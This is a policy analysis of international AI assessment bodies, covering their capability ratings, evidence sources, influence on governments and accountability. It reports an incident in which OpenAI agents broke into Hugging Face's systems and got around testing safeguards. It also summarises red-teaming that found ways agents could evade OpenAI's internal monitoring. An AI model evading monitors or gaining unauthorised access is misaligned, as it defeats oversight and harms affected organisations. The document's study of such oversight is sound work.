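Whether a model rates level 3 or level 4 depends on which version of the OECD's rule a reader applies. There is a case for level 4 if the model has to meet only most of a level's description, but if it has to meet every aspect, it stays at level 3 because it falls short in languages such as Tigrinya. Level 3 is the safer choice because the stricter version fits better with the OECD's aim of recording "robust and reliable performance".

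However, if the second rating were also 3, a ministry that looked only at the number would miss most of the progress since 2024. The OECD could avoid this by publishing a rating for each part of the scale, so that readers could see reasoning improve while language coverage lagged.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

As long as AI keeps improving, assessments based on old evidence will tend to underestimate it. The UN panel's requirement of broad consensus adds to this problem, because its forty members are least likely to agree quickly on new and surprising results.

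But test scores often exaggerate how useful AI is at work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. They also note that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real software work difficult, such as incomplete information and coordinating with others. An 80% success rate would also be too low for many employers.

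Summaries can exaggerate too. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that automated chemistry laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. In the body of the report, the tenfold increase is in the amount of data the laboratories produce. Faster data collection doesn't necessarily speed up the discovery of useful materials by the same amount, because scientists still have to interpret the data and work out whether anyone can manufacture the materials.

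A published score is therefore likely to be too low for the newest model and too high as a guide to how that model will perform in an office. The two errors matter to different readers, so they do not cancel out. A security ministry should assume that attackers have better tools than the latest report describes, while a labour ministry should be slower to conclude from a high score that employers can replace people.

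### Who produces the evidence?

None of the three publishers tests models itself. The UN panel took its scores for FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond from Epoch AI, its figure for Humanity's Last Exam from a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, and its estimates of task length from METR. Its account of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, cites Anthropic's own announcement and an article by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

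Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for relying on developers' evidence, in which they include "developer-adjacent" work such as the estimates of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling.

AI developers are largely the only source of large-scale evidence that requires access to a model's internal activity, its training data or records of how people use it. This is less true of benchmarks, because outsiders with enough money can run them on any model that is on sale.

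The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside citations to work from AI companies. Readers can see, for instance, that the GPQA score of over 80% that it cites comes from a company and that its estimate of task length does not. The UN panel could adopt the same system with little effort. This would address part of the Umeå researchers' complaint, though it would not correct a biased figure.

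Some company claims are also easier to check than others. The UN panel reports that after Mozilla began using advanced AI models, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but Mozilla had to decide that each bug was real enough to fix. Outsiders have no similar way to check a company's statement that its model refused to help with a biological weapon in private tests, so an assessment should give that statement less weight, even if the company is honest.

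Evidence is hardest to get about models that companies have not released. Bengio and colleagues say outsiders know particularly little about the systems companies use internally. One of the two systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was an unreleased OpenAI model. Public assessments may therefore be further behind what AI can do than their cut-off dates suggest, and assessors can't measure by how much.

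### What deeper access can show

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers gave outside evaluators much more access than before. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

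In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four evaluators are more likely than one to disagree publicly, though they can still miss a problem that falls between their scopes.

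An earlier test, published by METR as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), shows the value of such access. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by being rewarded for success, when the test began. A benchmark score could not have revealed these problems, because they lay in how the company supervised its agents.

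The Anthropic and embedded-assessor agreements came too late for the UN panel's July report and September brief, but the 2027 report can use whatever the evaluators publish. The international bodies are not parties to these agreements, so a company could withdraw access and cut off evidence to the UN and the OECD without breaking any promise to either.

The assessments also depend on METR. It supplied the task-length estimates in both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report, investigated the incident behind the panel's September brief, and now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR made a mistake in measuring AI agents, the mistake would probably appear in every major assessment. The international bodies would benefit from asking for a second evaluator's results on any very important finding.

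Government institutes could provide some of these. The international network of AI safety institutes, a group of government testing bodies from several countries, has run joint exercises since late 2024, including tests in different languages and of AI agents. The exercises have mainly helped the institutes learn how to test consistently, and have not produced regular ratings of the newest models. Joint testing is especially useful for languages, since a team in Kenya or Singapore can spot an unsafe answer that an evaluator who speaks only English would miss.

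The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the network among forums it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc". That is fair, particularly since China, which builds many of the leading models, is not a member. But unlike the UN panel, the network has staff who test models. If the institutes regularly tested new models and the panel interpreted the results, both bodies would depend less on developers, though the institutes would still need the companies' cooperation to test models before release.

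### Speed against review

The slowest assessments get the most thorough checking. Oweke points out that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, which leaves time for an extensive review of drafts. The UN panel, by contrast, wrote its first report in a few months. Oweke notes that the panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

Six years would be too long for AI, but a shorter review could have caught errors in the July report. In the chapter on the economy, the panel says that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the executive summary, it leaves out the country and changes the date, saying that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The panel also says that Firefox bug fixes increased by 1,000%, although its own numbers give an increase of at least 1,300%.

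Neither mistake affects the panel's main conclusions, and a careful outside reader could have found both within days. Larger problems take longer to assess. For example, deciding whether a study of young American workers is relevant to workers in Brazil requires people who know both labour markets and have time to argue about it.

The September brief sacrificed even more review for speed. OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face's systems in July, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, and the panel's unedited assessment followed about two months later. Guterres then encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* (2026). Criticism after publication can still improve a text, but only if the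 panel responds and readers learn what changed. Outside experts had a lot of complicated material to check, since around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The panel had good reason not to wait a year, because companies were already deploying AI agents and could use the brief's practical warnings about network isolation and passwords immediately. The brief's broader claim, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, was less urgent and more disputed. The panel could have published the account of the incident in September and sent the broader claim to outside reviewers for another month or two.

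The annual reports could similarly separate material that goes out of date quickly from material that lasts. Benchmark scores go out of date quickly but are easy to check, so the panel could post them monthly, with the date of each test and the name of whoever ran it. Explanations of why tests mislead, or why poor countries benefit less from AI, change slowly enough to go through a full outside review. The panel has said it will update its report throughout the year, and a dated table of scores would be an easy place to start.

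## What do governments do with the assessments?

Governments can quote an assessment in speeches, adopt its terms, use it to put a subject on a meeting's agenda, or change a law or budget because of it. Quotations are easy to find but may mean little. Changes to laws or budgets matter most, but governments seldom act for a single reason, so it is hard to trace these changes to an assessment.

### Citation

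Guterres often cites the UN Scientific Panel. When the panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, he told governments "do not wait" and said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, *'The science is here'*). On 24 November he told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But he proposed the panel's members himself, so his speeches are weak evidence that governments use its work.

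Governments talk about AI more than they used to. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, whereas five delegations mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That count covers mentions of AI, not of the panel, and speakers may have learned about AI from the news.

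People also credit the panel with advice it did not give. The Hindustan Times article *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, for example, described the panel's September brief as a UN call for a comprehensive review of the technology.

Guterres's remark about ignorance is somewhat persuasive, because after an AI accident a parliament could ask a minister why the government had ignored a published UN warning. But the minister could answer that no government had approved the text.

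### How the OECD's definition of AI entered law

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest case of an international text on AI changing national law. OECD governments adopted it in a Recommendation in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The United States copied much of the 2019 wording into a law passed in 2020. The EU took most of the revised wording into its AI Act in 2024, and a Council of Europe treaty from the same year uses almost the same words. EU legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that they wanted a definition closely aligned with the work of international organisations. A company whose software falls outside the definition does not have to meet the Act's duties for AI systems.

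However, the Recommendation is a text that governments negotiated and adopted, not an assessment. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the influence of the OECD's capability ratings or the UN panel's reports, which no government has approved.

Salvaggio traces the definition from the OECD to the UN panel's Preliminary Report. He argues that successive versions obscure the people who design and develop AI, and that policies based on the UN report will overlook them too. The table compares the wording he quotes.

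| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | UN Scientific Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| Autonomy | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying levels | Systems "vary in their levels" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying levels | Systems have "varying degrees" |
| What systems do | Make predictions, recommendations or decisions | Infer from input how to generate outputs | Infer from input how to generate outputs | "Perceive, learn and act", and infer how to generate outputs |

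Salvaggio correctly notes that the people mentioned in the 2019 version are missing from the 2026 version. The change was not steady, though, since the EU restored the word "designed", as he notes in his comparison. Even the 2019 version did not identify who designs the systems or who is responsible for them.

Dropping "human-defined" also made the law harder for developers to escape. They don't write down every objective of a modern system, because it picks up some from its training data. If the EU had kept the phrase, a company could have argued that its chatbot was not legally an AI system. The Act assigns responsibility in separate definitions of the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it.

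The UN panel's definition has no legal force. The panel also attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, in a passage that Salvaggio himself praises. His warning would matter more if a country writing its first AI law copied the panel's definition without saying who is responsible. That country would do better to start from the EU's text, including its definitions of provider and deployer.

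Salvaggio also complains that the panel takes its examples of harm from language models and its examples of benefit from other kinds of AI. The split isn't complete, because the panel credits general-purpose AI with reducing hospital paperwork. Still, a minister who reads that "AI" saves people's sight and "AI" breaks into companies could easily think the same kind of system does both.

Intergovernmental bodies also agree less on what their terms mean than their similar wording suggests. The panel says that current AI systems all learn from experience represented by data, but the OECD's rating for problem solving depends on rule-based programs, which mostly don't learn this way. In September 2026, Bengio was still asking governments for a common definition of an AI incident, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without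 one, two countries could count the same break-in differently, and nobody could tell whether such events were becoming more common.

### The Preliminary Report in Geneva

The panel's July report was due to go before governments at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres had told the panel in March that the report would be "a reference point for that Dialogue". Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue.

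States had dropped the idea of a negotiated declaration, so even a delegation that agreed with the whole report could not have turned it into a commitment there. But the panel had a guaranteed right to address 193 governments, which most scientists who write about AI do not have.

The main questions evidently remained open after Geneva. More than four months later, Guterres was still asking states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and the safeguards those risks require.

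The Dialogue may also influence the panel, which plans to take the Dialogue's results into account in later briefs, as Fudan University noted. That would be useful if delegates explained what evidence they lacked, but harmful if they mainly objected to findings they disliked.

### Did the September brief lead to the leaders' declaration?

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The same day, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks for three things:

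- Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

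Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the declaration at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission.

Guterres welcomed the declaration and the brief in a single statement (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). The evidence suggests that the panel's warning did not prompt the leaders to act, although his statement could easily give that impression.

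The leaders had begun recruiting one another before the brief came out. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Støre texted Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." The declaration doesn't mention the panel or its brief. It cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, but the leaders didn't need the panel to learn about the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed in July.

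Other people were also raising the subject. A few days before the brief, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development and won support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Hindustan Times reported. The signatories cite warnings from leading scientists and executives. Bengio is among the best known of those scientists, but he had been issuing such warnings for years before the UN appointed him, so it is hard to attribute the effect of the warnings to the panel.

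The declaration is not binding, and it doesn't create an agency, set any thresholds or establish a testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought it was the wrong response altogether. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said politicians were losing control of the companies, not the technology. He argued that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing existing laws, including those against computer attacks, while a global agreement would take years. If he is right, governments mainly lack the will to act, and a better assessment would change little.

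### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council's 23 September meeting on AI also had other origins. It was public the week before that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would take part, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), so planning had begun before the brief appeared. The Council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, before the panel existed. The Center on International Cooperation describes the 2026 meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

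The panel probably influenced what delegates heard more than whether they met. The organisers scheduled Bengio to speak first, ahead of Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Delegates could therefore compare OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the break-in with one that neither company had written. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Bengio told the Council "the dangers are real and imminent".

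The panel's co-chair also went beyond describing evidence. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted a common definition of incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and that he called for the licensing of frontier AI. He is entitled to his own opinions, but the panel makes no recommendations, and a diplomat listening to him would have had trouble telling its findings from his opinions.

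Governments drew different conclusions. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and France wanted an international framework, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. The United States opposed a global regulator and wanted each country to develop its own expertise and institutions.

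The American speech is a good test of Guterres's hope that shared facts will lead to workable solutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the frontier of AI was moving fast but said this was no reason to constrain it with new structures of global governance. His words appear in reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek version of the story by Zeff and colleagues. He and the panel agreed about the pace of progress, so more evidence of it would not have changed his answer, though they might still disagree about the size of the risks.

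### Changed decisions

Climate policy offers an example of good evidence that an assessment influenced a government, because public documents record each step. After the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, British ministers asked their official climate advisers to reconsider the national emissions target. The advisers drew on the report, and in June 2019 Parliament replaced the target of an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 with net zero by the same year.

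The International AI Safety Report may have contributed indirectly to a California law. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the state's governor published a report on frontier AI that drew on the international report, among many other sources. That September the state passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, in line with several of the group's ideas. But California had been debating such a law since early 2024 and might well have passed one without the international report.

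The main decisions of autumn 2026 are even harder to connect to an assessment. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that had no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. A few weeks earlier, the panel had questioned whether safeguards designed today would still work once AI agents could plan around them. Her statement doesn't contradict the panel, which had not asked for new laws, but it suggests that the brief had not persuaded her that Europe needed any.

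A government decision on the same subject as an assessment is not evidence that the assessment influenced it, either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to relieve AI companies of liability around the time of the panel's September brief, which discussed civil liability. But he said he was responding to a company that had asked for relief.

The UN panel has had little time to affect legislation, since its first report was only five months old in early December 2026. Any effect is also harder to see because, under its mandate, the panel makes no recommendations that a government could announce it is carrying out. A government would have to cite a finding and explain why it justified the decision. It is fairer to expect results from the International AI Safety Report, which has been available in full since January 2025.

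### Countries with little technical capacity

Supporters expect the greatest benefit in countries that cannot assess AI themselves. Fudan University argued that the panel's July report could partly make up for these countries' lack of information and let more countries discuss AI using the same evidence. The hope is reasonable, but Fudan University published it on the day the Geneva Dialogue opened, before anyone could know whether the report would have these effects.

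The most useful decisions for these countries may be small. Suppose a health ministry wants to buy a chatbot for rural clinics. It could learn from the panel's report to ask who had tested the product and to require a test in the languages its patients speak. It wouldn't need a computer scientist to do either. Outsiders would have almost no way to see the report's influence, because the ministry would have no reason to cite a UN report in a purchasing contract. A search for laws that name the panel could therefore miss its most valuable effects.

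But reading the report would not help the ministry run the test. Fudan University notes that without computing power, data and testing platforms, many countries will struggle to move from using AI to influencing it. The leaders behind the September declaration, including the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, asked for access to expertise and trusted evaluation as well as common standards. The UN could find out how much the reports help by asking ministries in the 118 countries outside the main AI discussions which decisions they have used the reports for. If it published the answers before the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, states would have some evidence of whether the reports are used when they consider the panel's future.

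## Who holds these bodies to account?

Governments may decide in September 2027 whether the UN Scientific Panel continues. Until then, a government that finds a serious mistake in one of the panel's reports can complain, but cannot make the panel correct it. The OECD and the International AI Safety Report are accountable to other people, and most outsiders have little influence over either.

### A three-part test

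Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out a widely used definition of accountability in 2007. People are accountable if they have to explain and justify what they did to a forum that can question them and judge their answers, and if they may face consequences. A hospital that publishes its death rates is open, but it becomes accountable when a health board can ask why the rate rose and replace the managers if they have no good answer.

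Accountability is harder to arrange for scientists than for hospital managers, because a forum that can punish experts for mistakes can also punish them for accurate but unwelcome findings. The consequences should therefore depend on how the experts worked, not on what they found. For example, governments should be able to get a misquotation of a study corrected, but not to get a finding withdrawn because it embarrasses a company.

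| | Do the authors have to explain? | Who can question them? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | To member governments, about the programme of work | The OECD's committees and its Council | Members can change the programme, the budget or the leadership |
| International AI Safety Report | In the text: they must state limits and disagreements | Government nominees, before publication | A state can withdraw its support; Britain can stop hosting the secretariat |
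| UN Scientific Panel | Through updates to the General Assembly and disclosure of interests | The General Assembly, up to twice a year | The Assembly can appoint other people after three years or let the panel lapse |

The OECD has the strongest formal accountability of these bodies. Its Secretary-General answers to a Council of the 38 member governments, which controls the budget. But these governments supervise the programme, not the individual ratings. The project team has invited criticism of the ratings, so a computer scientist who thinks AI vision should be rated 4 can write to it. But the team is not obliged to reply to the scientist, or to China, which is not an OECD member.

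The main gap in accountability for the International AI Safety Report comes after publication. Government nominees can question the writers about a draft, but no forum meets to question them about the finished text. British members of parliament can question ministers about the UK AI Security Institute, which supplies most of the secretariat, but this helps only one country. The United States put pressure on the writers by declining to support the second edition, but it does not seem to have identified an error for them to answer.

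### The General Assembly as a forum

The UN panel has the largest forum of the three. On 19 June 2026, about 35 delegations questioned or addressed its co-chairs in under three hours. Each country had three minutes and each group of countries had five, and the microphone cut out when the time was up. According to the timings in UN Transcripts, the co-chairs spent just under half an hour replying.

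Many questions therefore went unanswered. The United Kingdom asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, and how members and non-members had divided the drafting. Ressa returned to the British statement in the last minute of the meeting, but only to say how much the panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, invited delegations to send further questions in writing and said the panel would report back. If the panel published written replies, other governments and outside scientists could check them, which would make the panel more accountable.

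The meeting was also held too early, twelve days before the panel published its report, so the delegates were asking about a text they had not read. South Korea's representative asked to see it before the Geneva Dialogue. A meeting a month or two after publication would be more useful, because delegates could ask about particular findings and the evidence for them.

The UN General Assembly asked for updates "up to twice a year", so a year with no updates would comply.

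The Assembly can impose consequences, but only crudely. Members serve for three years, and the resolution has no procedure for removing them earlier. This protects experts who offend a powerful government, but also those who stop doing the work. As UN "experts on mission", the members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and UN rules cover their conduct. Those rules might allow the UN to end an appointment for serious misconduct, but they are not designed to deal with scientific errors in a chapter.

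The Assembly can also let the panel lapse at the 2027 review. But a government that pushed for this because it objected to one chapter would threaten the work of all forty experts, a response out of proportion to most errors.

Responsibility for mistakes is divided, too. In the disclaimer to its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes responsibility for the content and states that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations, although the UN holds the copyright and provides the staff. The disclaimer is useful because it makes it harder for UN officials to claim a right to edit the text. But a reader who finds an error has to raise it with the panel's forty experts, who are unpaid and have other jobs.

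Oweke points out that the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs also have to administer the rules of procedure they write. If a member thought a co-chair had broken a rule, the co-chairs and vice-chairs would interpret that rule.

### Who pays for the panel?

Because the resolution provided no new money, the panel relies on its four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Its secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them.

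Donors can stop paying at any time, without giving a reason or winning a vote, which gives them a kind of influence that the General Assembly lacks.

The General Assembly encouraged donations from the private sector, financial institutions and foundations as well as governments. The resolution would allow Google or OpenAI to pay for the panel's next retreat, as long as the UN made the contribution public. No AI company is among the donors so far, and the panel would be wise to rule out such gifts before a company offers one.

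The resolution requires contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of four names barely meets that standard. Readers can't tell whether Germany paid for most of the panel's work or a few air fares, or whether Spain gave money or a venue in Madrid. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a panel warning about concentrated power depends on three rich governments and a fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. (Pierre Omidyar, who set up the Omidyar Network, founded eBay.)

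The critics have a connection to the same donor. A one-sentence editor's note under their article discloses that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received a grant from the Omidyar Network. Few funders support independent work on AI, so such overlaps are hard to avoid, but disclosing them takes little effort.

### Who drafts?

The July report names 21 people in the secretariat, about one for every two members of the panel. Nine of them, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Three from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. The other nine, from five UN bodies including UNESCO, the ITU and the UN human rights office, were rapporteurs, who usually record and summarise discussions.

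According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work" but provides logistical, administrative and "other substantive support" when the panel asks for it. The word "substantive" is broad and could cover tasks such as summarizing. Someone who condenses four pages of notes into two paragraphs chooses what to leave out, even though they don't direct the science.

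The panel has partly dealt with this. Its three drafting staff report to the panel on the content and language of the text, and to their university only on administrative matters. This separation is sensible, although the staff must also share what they produce with the rest of the secretariat. The report describes no such arrangement for the rapporteurs, some of whom come from agencies that supply the panel with evidence. UNESCO, for instance, provided three rapporteurs and figures on teachers.

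Tucker and colleagues object mainly to the secretariat being in the digital office. That office has its own policy mandate, so it has an interest in reports that make a strong case for UN action on AI. Governments seem to have foreseen the problem. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the digital office, but the office became the coordinator anyway.

There is no public evidence that UN staff have changed a finding, but outsiders would have no way to tell if they had. The British question about who drafted what was a good one, and the panel could answer it in one page.

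### The IPCC and the Himalayan glaciers

An error can get past a much longer review than the AI panel has time for, as one did at the IPCC. In its 2007 report on the effects of climate change, the IPCC said the likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", was very high. Many of those glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt nearly so fast.

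The cited source was a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation group. WWF had relied on a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which reported a glaciologist's remarks rather than a published study. The date may also come partly from a misreading of a 1996 paper, which predicted that glaciers outside the polar regions would lose most of their area by 2350.

Some reviewers had questioned the passage in draft, but the authors did not address their comments properly. Government approval didn't help either, because the claim was in a chapter on Asia, not in the summary that delegates review sentence by sentence.

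The error became widely known more than two years later. In November 2009 the Indian government released a paper that disputed that the glaciers were retreating rapidly, and Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Graham Cogley, a glaciologist at Trent University in Canada, then traced the citations back to the magazine article. In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

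That March, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its August report, the Council judged the assessment process successful overall but recommended stronger checks on how authors respond to reviewers, clearer rules for sources that had not been peer-reviewed, a policy on conflicts of interest and shorter terms for the IPCC's leaders.

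Governments adopted many of these reforms over the next two years. They also approved a procedure that lets anyone report a possible error and requires the IPCC to assess it and publish a correction if needed. They did not accept every recommendation. The Council wanted outsiders on a new executive committee, for example, but the IPCC filled it with its own office-holders.

The IPCC case eventually had all three parts of accountability. An outsider could follow the citations and demand an explanation, an independent body examined the procedures, and governments changed them. But this took a public scandal, and the IPCC's chair had at first ridiculed a government that was partly right.

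### The World Bank's altered rankings

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report failed in a different way. From 2003 the Bank scored countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. It soon began to rank them, and by the end the ranking covered 190 economies. Governments changed laws to move up and ministers boasted when they did, so even a few places in the ranking mattered to them.

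In 2017 Bank staff were about to publish a ranking that put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was then asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. Staff reviewed China's data and changed several entries, and the published report ranked China 78th again. Other changes affected Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the edition published in 2019.

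Staff had changed the data before publication, so readers could not have found the changes by checking the published tables. Economists had criticised the method for years. Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, publicly questioned the treatment of Chile in January 2018 and left the Bank soon afterwards, but the rankings continued. In June 2020, people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data, which led the Bank to suspend the report that August and later hire a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate.

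WilmerHale concluded in September 2021 that staff had changed China's data under pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva, who by then led the IMF, denied wrongdoing. The IMF's board kept her in her post after deciding that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

The Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day the findings became public. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies without ranking them overall. The Bank publishes the detailed data behind the scores so that others can reproduce them.

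### How would an error in an AI assessment come to light?

An outsider found the glacier error by following footnotes, and the altered rankings came to light because insiders reported their colleagues. AI assessments need to allow both kinds of check, but they are currently much better set up for outsiders to trace sources than for insiders to report misconduct.

The UN panel's July report has 386 numbered references, many of them free to read. A patient reader could find a claim based on a weak source, as Cogley did. Tests on unreleased models are an exception, because the citation may lead only to a company's description of its own results.

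Undue pressure on the text would be harder to detect. The panel's members have some protection that the World Bank's staff lacked, because the UN pays them no salary and nobody can easily remove them. The secretariat's staff are more exposed, because their careers depend on the UN. Members discuss concerns about pressure only among themselves. The panel also has confidentiality arrangements, which keep lobbyists away from the drafts but could discourage a member from telling anyone outside if colleagues ignored a complaint.

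The panel could reduce this risk with little effort by logging every change made to a finding after a working group has agreed it, including who asked for the change and why. Ordinary word-processing software already records most of this. The log could stay private unless someone complained, in which case an outside reviewer could read it.

The OECD also publishes scores, but it is less likely to repeat the Bank's experience because it rates AI in general, not countries. A score of 3 for AI vision doesn't embarrass any government. The risk would grow if the OECD ranked countries or named companies.

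Once somebody finds an error, the authors need a way to correct it that readers will notice. The OECD publishes lists of corrections to its books. The panel has begun to number the versions of its briefs, and the file that Tucker and colleagues criticised in October was labelled "Version 1". Numbering is a good start, but readers also need a list of what changed and why, which separates corrections of mistakes from updates that reflect new research or changes in the world. Otherwise, a minister's adviser may assume that a figure changed because AI improved, when the panel was correcting a misread table.

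The panel's FAQ has no entry on how to report a mistake. The panel could easily start publishing corrections with its July report, which gives inconsistent figures for new jobs in the United States and for bug fixes in Firefox. Two dated lines on its website would correct them and show other readers that mistakes are worth reporting.

### Five proposals and what they would cost

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues made five proposals for the panel. They think the panel can carry out the first three itself but needs member states and the UN Secretariat for the last two.

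| Proposal | Who would act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how the panel weighs evidence, ranks topics and settles disagreements | The panel | Members' time, and less freedom to improvise |
| Publish meeting summaries, evidence received and replies to expert comments | The panel | Staff time, and possibly less frank discussion |
| Set out competing views, with fixed terms for the strength of evidence | The panel | Longer reports, and splits that opponents can exploit |
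| Publish interests and donors' terms, and set up a standing committee on conflicts | States and the UN Secretariat | Administration, and some experts may decline to serve |
| Pool donations, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat | States and the UN Secretariat | Donors may give less, and moving staff takes time |

#### A published method

Writing down its methods would be the easiest step for the panel, because it has already worked out many of them. Guterres told members at their first meeting that they would establish their working methods within a few months. They have since described working groups, an editorial group and a final sign-off, but only in speeches, not in a document that anyone can hold them to.

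A short set of rules with a date for revising them would suit the UN panel well, and would address the concern that a young panel should not commit itself to rules too early. The EU takes a similar approach with its own panel of AI experts. Under the regulation that governs that panel, *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), members adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, covering voting among other things, and review them at least every two years. The EU's secretariat also has to agree to the rules, which gives officials more say than the UN panel should accept.

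#### Published deliberations

The second proposal is the hardest to judge. The panel held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day in-person meeting to produce its first report, so even brief summaries would be a lot of work for a small staff. The more serious worry is that experts will stop saying what they think.

Some evidence on this comes from central banking. In 1993, members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that publication made members less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found in 2018 that it led less experienced members to prepare better and use more data, but also to take less part in open debate.

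Scientists on a UN panel might react more strongly than central bankers, who risk bad headlines if they say something unpopular. Some of the panel's members are citizens of countries whose governments punish critics, and they have to discuss subjects such as surveillance and democracy. Ressa told the General Assembly that she used to receive an average of 90 hate messages an hour, and that her own government had tried to jail her.

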